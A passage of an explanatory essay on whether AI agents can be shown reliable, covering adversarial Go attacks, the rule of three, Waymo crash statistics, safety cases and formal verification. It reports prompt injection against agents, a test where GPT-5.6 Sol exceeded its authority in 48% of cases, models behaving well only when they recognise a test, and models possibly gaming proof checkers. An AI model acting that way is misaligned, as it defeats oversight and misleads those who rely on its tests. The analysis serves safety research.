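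Another approach, which Tseng and colleagues thought promising, is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods in a different game. The resulting players were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a new attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

In these experiments, attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a version of KataGo that never changed. They may lack these advantages elsewhere. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit suspicious use and update the model when it discovers an attack. It can't do this once it has released the weights for anyone to download. Attacks may also carry over from one system to another. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo,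 two other superhuman programs.

Language models also remained vulnerable to hostile inputs in 2026. Agents read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, and some contain instructions meant to misdirect them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences for such agents, found that limiting where an agent may get the details of an action worked better than trying to recognise hostile text, since attackers can adapt to any filter. For example, if the refund agent can take a bank account number only from the airline's own records, no email can make it send the money elsewhere. This finding supports the engineers' case for containment more than the hope of training a model that nobody can mislead.

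### Evidence that training and reasoning help

Broader training makes many unfamiliar cases familiar. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier that was first trained on many more photographs. It averaged 56% accuracy on heavily pixelated images, compared with 20% for the smaller networks. Copies of the larger classifier still differed from one another far more on damaged images than on ordinary ones, so the extra training raised average accuracy but did not fully determine how each copy would behave.

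Giving a system more time to reason can also help. The original Go attacker won 97% of its games when the system used 4,096 visits per move, but 72% of a smaller sample when it used ten million. That is about 2,400 times as much search, and each move would take more than an hour on a high-end home computer. Extra search helped far more after the nine rounds of training. Going from 512 visits to 4,096 then cut one new attacker's success rate from 81% to 4%. This suggests that extra reasoning works best when the network already evaluates the position roughly correctly.

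The best evidence against the critics comes from tasks designed to be new, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions. People can solve all of them without special training. The organisers report official scores only on unpublished games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as a way to keep models from seeing the tasks beforehand.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the setups that produced the model's two very different scores. In the standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself during a game. The other setup preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

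| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both columns, so the gap shows that most of its failures in the standard setup came from losing information it needed later, not from an inability to work out the games. More reasoning generally made up for some of this loss, but keeping the earlier reasoning worked much better and cost less. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

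The gap also shows how much performance a user can lose by changing the scaffold. A company that connected Astra to its own memory software might get scores closer to those in the left-hand column, even though the model had nearly perfect scores elsewhere. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where deciding what to write down is part of the task.

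Progress has been very fast. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. For November, it lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Many smaller models released that autumn scored below 11%. The scores may come from different setups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Even near-perfect scores don't show how the models would cope with every kind of new task. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and it doesn't call Astra an AGI. No one in the games tries to mislead the player, as a dishonest customer might.

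### A list or an endless supply

Optimists expect developers to find and fix rare failures until few are left. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, exceeded its authority in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

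Pessimists reply that removing a known failure is the easy part. KataGo also stopped losing to the original attacker, but then lost to the next one. Worden argues that without a theory of the network, an unsafe case may lie arbitrarily close to one the model has passed, perhaps differing by only a few words. Many models have trouble with reworded requests, which makes this plausible but doesn't show how many such cases exist.

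Both sides could be right about different systems. The answer depends on whether the number of flaws grows more slowly than their frequency falls. In this invented example, each flaw affects different tasks:

| How often each flaw causes a failure | Flaws in system A | Failures they cause | Flaws in system B | Failures they cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 100 | 1% |
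| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | 0.008% | 10,000 | 1% |

Fixing the 30 most common flaws in system A would cut its failure rate from about 1.25% to 0.05%. The same number of repairs in system B would cut its rate only from 4% to 2.8%, and reaching 1% would take 1,110 repairs. Developers could still reach 1% if one repair fixed hundreds of related flaws. Dario Amodei expects this, saying that training on enough tasks carries over to other tasks.

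In Go, repairs for one attack carried over poorly to others. People found different rings about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked in 2023 whether the program had one or two bugs or "a huge field of miscalibrations", and later experiments point to the second. Tseng and colleagues still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Defending against any one attack took little computing power, but in their nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. More efficient ways to find attacks would therefore help defenders as well.

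Language models learn from much more varied material than a program trained only by playing against itself, so repairs to them may carry over better to new attacks. Researchers could test this by training new attackers after each repair and measuring how much more effort a successful attack takes.

For ordinary use, developers can ignore the rarest flaws once their combined effect is small enough. But a hostile user needs only one flaw, so safety depends on how much effort it takes to find one. After nine rounds of training, the last attacker still beat KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and it had used about a quarter as much computing power as its opponent. Having to make that much effort would deter someone who wanted a single undeserved refund, but it might not deter a criminal group that could use the same flaw against every company running the model.

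## Can very high reliability be demonstrated before use?

A system can be reliable without anybody knowing it. Suppose an airline tests two refund agents on 100 requests each, and one fails once in a million requests while the other fails once in 1,000. The worse agent still has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes, so the trial does little to tell them apart. The airline needs more evidence to claim higher reliability.

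### The rule of three

Assume that an agent has the same chance q of failing on every request, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it does handle them all, we can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

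q ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. By this rule, showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests takes 30,000 trials without a failure. The aviation target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

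An agent has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. If the agent fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

These numbers are manageable for most office work. Demonstrating 99.9% to 99.999% reliability takes between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure, and a service with a million requests a day handles 30,000 in 43 minutes. The rule's conditions are harder to meet. The trials have to resemble real use, somebody has to notice every failure, and the system must stay the same afterwards.

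### Why testing can't reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 applied this to software that people's lives depend on. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

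Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, removing the first half-dozen bugs had cut the share of inputs that caused a failure from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

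Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably still include no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system over 300 times more reliable than it is. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore expose shared errors in fairly unreliable programs but can't rule them out in very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding reliability target or give up trying to confirm the original one by experiment.

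Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. An observer can conclude from those 1,000 hours that the program will probably run for a million only if they more or less believed it before the test. Very strong claims about reliability therefore depend on evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the program works.

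There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the flight computer's target in about 16 months if the system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion but denied other writers' claims that they had set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

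They also noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. AI developers are in this position, since with a million copies of an agent they could run three billion hours of tests in about four months. But if the grader is another model with the same blind spots as the agent, it will pass certain failures no matter how many trials they run.

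### What aviation does instead

Airliners have relied on software for decades, although nobody could show by testing that it met the numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's software standard of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because its writers had found no method they trusted for estimating the probability of remaining errors. Instead, the standard controls how companies develop the software, with written requirements, reviews and prescribed tests. Aircraft designers also analyse how each part could fail, prefer simple designs and small changes to proven ones, and use separate backups.

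Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice doesn't show that a product has reached the required level. They paraphrased the regulators as demanding a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. There is a similar tension in the general safety standard IEC 61508, which, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, SIL 4, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

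Most of aviation's methods work for the ordinary software around an AI model, but few work for the model itself:

| Practice | Software around the model | The neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled development | Engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it | Developers can document the data and training, but can't point to the weights that meet a requirement |
| Analysis of the design | Engineers can read the code and work out how it could fail | Researchers can measure every weight but can seldom predict rare failures |
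| Simple designs and small changes | Practical for a spending limit or a permission check | Large networks have billions of weights, and developers replace them every few months |
| Redundancy | Spare servers protect against hardware faults | Several models can check each other, but often share mistakes |

Under guidance from the early 1990s, Britain's nuclear regulators instead barred plant designers from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. An AI company could likewise assume the highest failure rate consistent with its model's test results, and design everything else to cope with it. But it would have to resist commercial pressure to claim greater reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor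 had a target of one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than that of its predecessor, Sizewell B.

### The evidence from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how much evidence developers can collect when the job is well defined. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American roads have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless car does better than the lower figure would take about 270 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate close to that figure to within 20% would take nearly nine billion miles, enough to record about 96 deaths.

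*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, estimated that developers would need to drive autonomous vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. RAND's announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), added that it might be impossible to establish the cars' reliability with certainty before the public used them.

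Waymo got its miles by carrying passengers. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to other cities over the following years. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
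| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about three. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

For the benchmark, Waymo uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash even though both drivers were in it, so counting crashes would make people look safer than they are.

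Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate it uses for human drivers. Without that correction, its cars would still show about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher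 than that of human drivers. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare them separately. It groups them with serious injuries instead. Its total mileage matches the 270 million miles calculated above, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. The calculation also uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with national averages.

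The record also applies only under certain conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. These cities get little snow, and remote staff advise the cars in confusing situations. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the cars can beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and not all of those miles are. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi (2026) adds in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that the remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed and that Waymo suspended its service for the day. Millions of miles with working lights had given little evidence of how the fleet would cope when so many cars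 needed help at once.

### From one job to any job

Waymo's record is good evidence that a system built largely on neural networks can do dangerous work more safely than the average person. But driving is unusual because it has a convenient unit of work, obvious failures and decades of human statistics. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers can't use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because they don't know how to compare the demands of the two. So even if an agent handles refunds perfectly, an employer may learn little from that about how well it would handle payroll.

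Testing each job separately would take a lot of labor. If a person needs ten minutes to check each result, checking 30,000 trials takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Testing 1,000 different jobs would take about 2,500 years of work, and a general system could also encounter jobs that nobody had listed. Automatic grading would greatly reduce this labor, but it works mostly for tasks such as mathematics and programming.

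A 2025 study by the US National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, addresses the wider problem and includes a research agenda. According to Carchidi, its central warning is that machine learning won't match the great engineering achievements of the twentieth century, such as aeroplanes, cars and nuclear technology, until it is fit for work in which failures can injure people.

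Building on that warning, Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into neurosymbolic AI for safety-critical uses, along with new ways to evaluate such systems. He also wants officials to consider "autonomy readiness levels", a scale for systems that must act on their own as conditions change.

His claim that even the most capable models can't be trusted unsupervised where failures cause harm is too strong, given Waymo's record. Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, although they have remote help and operate in a restricted area. His better argument is that such statistics aren't a guarantee. A guarantee would cover situations that are new to the cars, as the San Francisco power cut was. But the failures of current networks don't show that neurosymbolic systems could provide such a guarantee, and those systems would have to meet the same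 standard of evidence.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, developers in several industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They begin with a precise claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so developers must specify what they are claiming. Developers then break the claim into smaller ones and provide evidence for each.

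For example, an airline with 1,000 refund requests a day might claim that its agent will never lose it more than 15,000 dollars in a day. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- No refund exceeds 300 dollars, because a separate program blocks larger ones. The evidence is a review of that program's code.
- The agent wrongly pays fewer than one request in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 clean trials on a random sample of recent requests.
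- Staff will notice a surge in refunds and stop the agent within an hour. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

If the claim about the agent were false and it began paying everyone, the loss would still be limited to about $12,500, as long as the other two claims were true and requests arrived evenly through the day. A safety case can therefore be strong even when the evidence about the model is weak.

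Waymo uses a safety case to justify releasing its software. Waymo identifies possible hazards, sets criteria that each new version must meet and has the process independently reviewed. After release, it uses the crash record as a check but doesn't treat it as proof that the cars are safe enough. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also introduced safety cases. A developer of general models can more easily make a convincing case for a narrow claim, such as that a model can't reach the internet from its test environment, than for the claim that the model will do any job dependably.

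A safety case also depends on its assumptions. Suppose a developer's evidence supports a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is wrong and the system fails once in 100 tasks. The overall chance of failure on a task is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the developer's figure. More tests that rely on the same assumption wouldn't improve the overall figure. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that cautious engineers should assume the system always fails when an assumption is false. In 2011 they wrote that they would emphasize this kind of doubt more if they were rewriting their original paper.

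### When the model changes

Evidence that a developer gathered on one model is weaker evidence about the next. Pan and colleagues therefore propose that every reliability case list the changes that require new tests. Richard Sutton wants agents to modify themselves, and Pan and colleagues would treat every lasting modification of this kind as a repair that needs testing.

A repair can make a system less safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, so engineers can't assume that a program is at least as reliable after a fix as before it. They can become confident in the fix only by running the program for a long time without a failure.

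A good history with earlier models helps less than a developer might hope. If n products from the same development process have all met their target, and an observer had no prior opinion of the process, the chance that the next product will also meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight successful models in a row, the formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of success. This is probably too high, because the formula assumes that every model has the same chance of success, and a new model may have abilities and tasks that none of the others had. It also assumes that the developer knows all eight met the target.

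Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics on each. This works for estimating the overall effect of its service, but it could hide a bad release. A new version that caused serious crashes at the human rate would have about two in its first ten million miles. Adding those to the record would reduce Waymo's advantage over human drivers only from 95% to about 92%.

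Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by rerunning the old tests. With an automatic grader and many copies of a model, 30,000 trials may take only a few hours. Developers can't recover evidence from real use so quickly. If a developer replaces its model every three months, no version will be in use for longer than that, although a popular service may handle a great many requests in that time.

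### When a model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would have increased confidence that the cars were clean without revealing the problem.

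Nobody has to program a language model to notice a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes said, during safety evaluations, that it thought it was in one. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but if it does, the rule of three needs a correction. Let a be the share of trials that a model recognises as tests, and assume that it never fails on those. After n clean trials, the limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is

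3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, 30,000 trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, rather than one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, they support no claim about its failure rate. Developers can't easily measure how many trials the model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The problem affects tests of conduct much more than tests of skill. A model that can't read a smudged invoice won't be able to read it in a test either, so tests of skill remain fairly informative, though a model might take more care if it thinks someone is checking. But an agent that would exceed its authority when nobody is watching could easily behave well for the length of a test.

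Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real requests from the past. This works well for single answers but less well for agents, whose actions affect what happens next. If an agent asks a customer a question that nobody asked in the original conversation, the tester has to invent the reply, which may reveal that it is a test. Waymo's miles don't have this weakness, because its cars were carrying real passengers in real traffic, but Waymo could collect most of those miles only after putting the cars into service.

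## Can mathematical proof supply what testing cannot?

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input the program could receive. Nobody has to choose a representative sample of cases, and the proof holds even if an AI system behaves better when it recognises a test. In formal verification, engineers write such a proof in a form that a computer can check step by step.

Take a program that sorts numbers. A tester could try it on every possible order of ten different numbers in about 3.6 million runs, but 20 numbers have more than two billion billion orders. Verification starts instead with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For sorting, it has two clauses:

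- The output is in order, so no number is smaller than the one before it.
- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in a new list. The new list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. The proof shows that each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one number to it. So if the program works for every list of n numbers, it also works for every list of n + 1, and therefore for lists of any length. This kind of reasoning is called induction. No method can decide for every possible program whether it meets its specification, but *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* points out that much real code is simple enough to verify mostly by induction.

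If the engineers forget the second clause, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, and the proof would still be valid. A subtler mistake is to require the same values but not the same number of copies of each. Given refunds of 80, 50 and 80 dollars, the program could then return just 50 and 80, and one customer would go unpaid.

### An unreliable author and a strict checker

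Proofs about software used to be very expensive because experts wrote them by hand. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Language models can now write such proofs in languages like Lean or Rocq, where a small conventional program checks each step. Their mistakes therefore do much less harm here than in other work. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense," because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

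Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In the other 5% of cases the engineers get no proof, but they never get a false one, provided that the checker works. With a checker, only one attempt has to succeed, whereas a majority vote requires most of them to. But more attempts won't help if the claim is false or the model lacks an essential idea. The way a system is described matters too. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a model can write a formal description of a system that is correct but makes it very hard to prove anything about the system.

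In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. Mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read, discuss and reuse its proof, and nobody would do that for thousands of tedious lines about a program. Automatic checking answers much of this objection because people no longer have to read the proof, though they still have to read the specification. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) adds that AI has increased the need for verification, because agents now write programs that people don't fully understand.

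### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics suits this method best. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Georges Gonthier's checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of 2005, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Fermat's claim itself fits on one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), so mathematicians can easily agree that the formal version matches what Fermat meant.

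Software is harder to specify. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks and uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

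The proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. They show that each program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions: each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor, and Linux behaves as it does in the researchers' model.

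The proofs don't cover library code that the test programs never reach, or versions compiled for other processors. They also don't show that the libraries give correct results, so a compression library could still return the wrong file without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Claude also repaired some of the code before proving anything about it, and it found no proof for some test programs, so the figure of 123 libraries counts only successes and can't be read as a success rate.

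Comparing those few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years overstates the progress, because the seL4 team proved that its code meets a detailed specification, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. Even so, proof clearly takes far less work than it used to.

Google DeepMind proved properties closer to what users care about. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled program, the version that a processor runs. The proof covered a test program for one-to-one messaging and not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It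 also did not cover group chats, the phone apps or key generation, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

Other researchers are extending the method to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an end-to-end proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most servers and many personal computers.

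### What people still have to trust

DeepMind's proof depends on about 26,000 lines that the checker can't verify. These lines specify what Signal should do and how the processor behaves. They are only 0.4% as long as the proof, but they would fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page, and a mistake in them could invalidate the guarantee.

Such mistakes do occur. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the specification of an encryption library that Cryspen, another company, had formally verified. Symbolic Software is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check a claim about a published constant. Errors can also lie in the software that a verified program needs in order to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding many unusual inputs to a verified compression program revealed a memory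 error in Lean's runtime.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Anyone can reproduce the failure described in a bug report, but a proof is a claim about every possible case, and one wrong definition can undermine it. When verification took years, experts staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others reviewed their definitions. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts could review.

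A model that makes millions of attempts might also find a flaw in the checker and get a false proof accepted. Keles says that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this risk in mind, and that a separate validation tool is becoming standard.

Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a definition, the proof checker or the processor is seriously flawed. Then there is a 99% chance that the program will never fail in the way they have ruled out, and a 1% chance that they have no guarantee at all. For a system that performs a million tasks a day, that is far better than a 99% success rate, which would mean about 10,000 failures every day.

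### From programs to the world

Most of an AGI's work would affect people and objects as well as data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proof to such work, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the chance of harm is below a stated limit.

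For a warehouse robot, the world model would describe how the robot, the shelves and the workers move, and the specification might require that the robot never hit anyone at more than a certain speed. Nobody would need to understand the robot's neural network, as long as everything the robot did passed the verifier's checks.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

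| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, compared with models that people have made | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
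| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that use some concepts learned by a network | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
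| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | An endless search that starts where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

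They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for instance with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser model of its users.

Two of the proposal's co-authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had gone further in 2023, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof, unlike a test, would still hold for a system much cleverer than its makers.

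Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple hardware and build up from it, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of chips. Each sensor, memory chip and processor would come with its own proof and reveal any tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues list some of the pair's more immediate ideas, such as DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date.

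Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI is hard to defend. Waymo has collected good evidence that its cars are safe without proving it mathematically. But Tegmark and Omohundro are most concerned about systems that might try to escape human control, which Waymo's cars don't do.

The most direct attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. A powerful AI would propose ways to run something like an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let through only those that come with a proof. ARIA began by funding mathematicians and computer scientists to develop languages for world models and specifications, and other teams to study industrial uses. As general-purpose models became good at writing proofs, the programme focused more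 on these tools and less on training its own AI. The large proofs of 2026 came from companies instead, and they were about software, which needs a far simpler world model than a power grid does.

### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about the physical world is only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

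(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 90%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. Engineers would have to establish that figure by comparing the model with the world, so the limits of testing apply again.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers prove a system safe for everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do. Suppose workers in the warehouse model can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. The robot travels at 1 metre a second and brakes steadily to a stop in one second. In that time a worker can cover 2 metres and the robot half a metre, so the robot must start braking whenever anyone comes within 2.5 metres to be standing still by the time they reach it. But it would hardly move in a busy aisle, and the proof wouldn't apply to a worker who ran.

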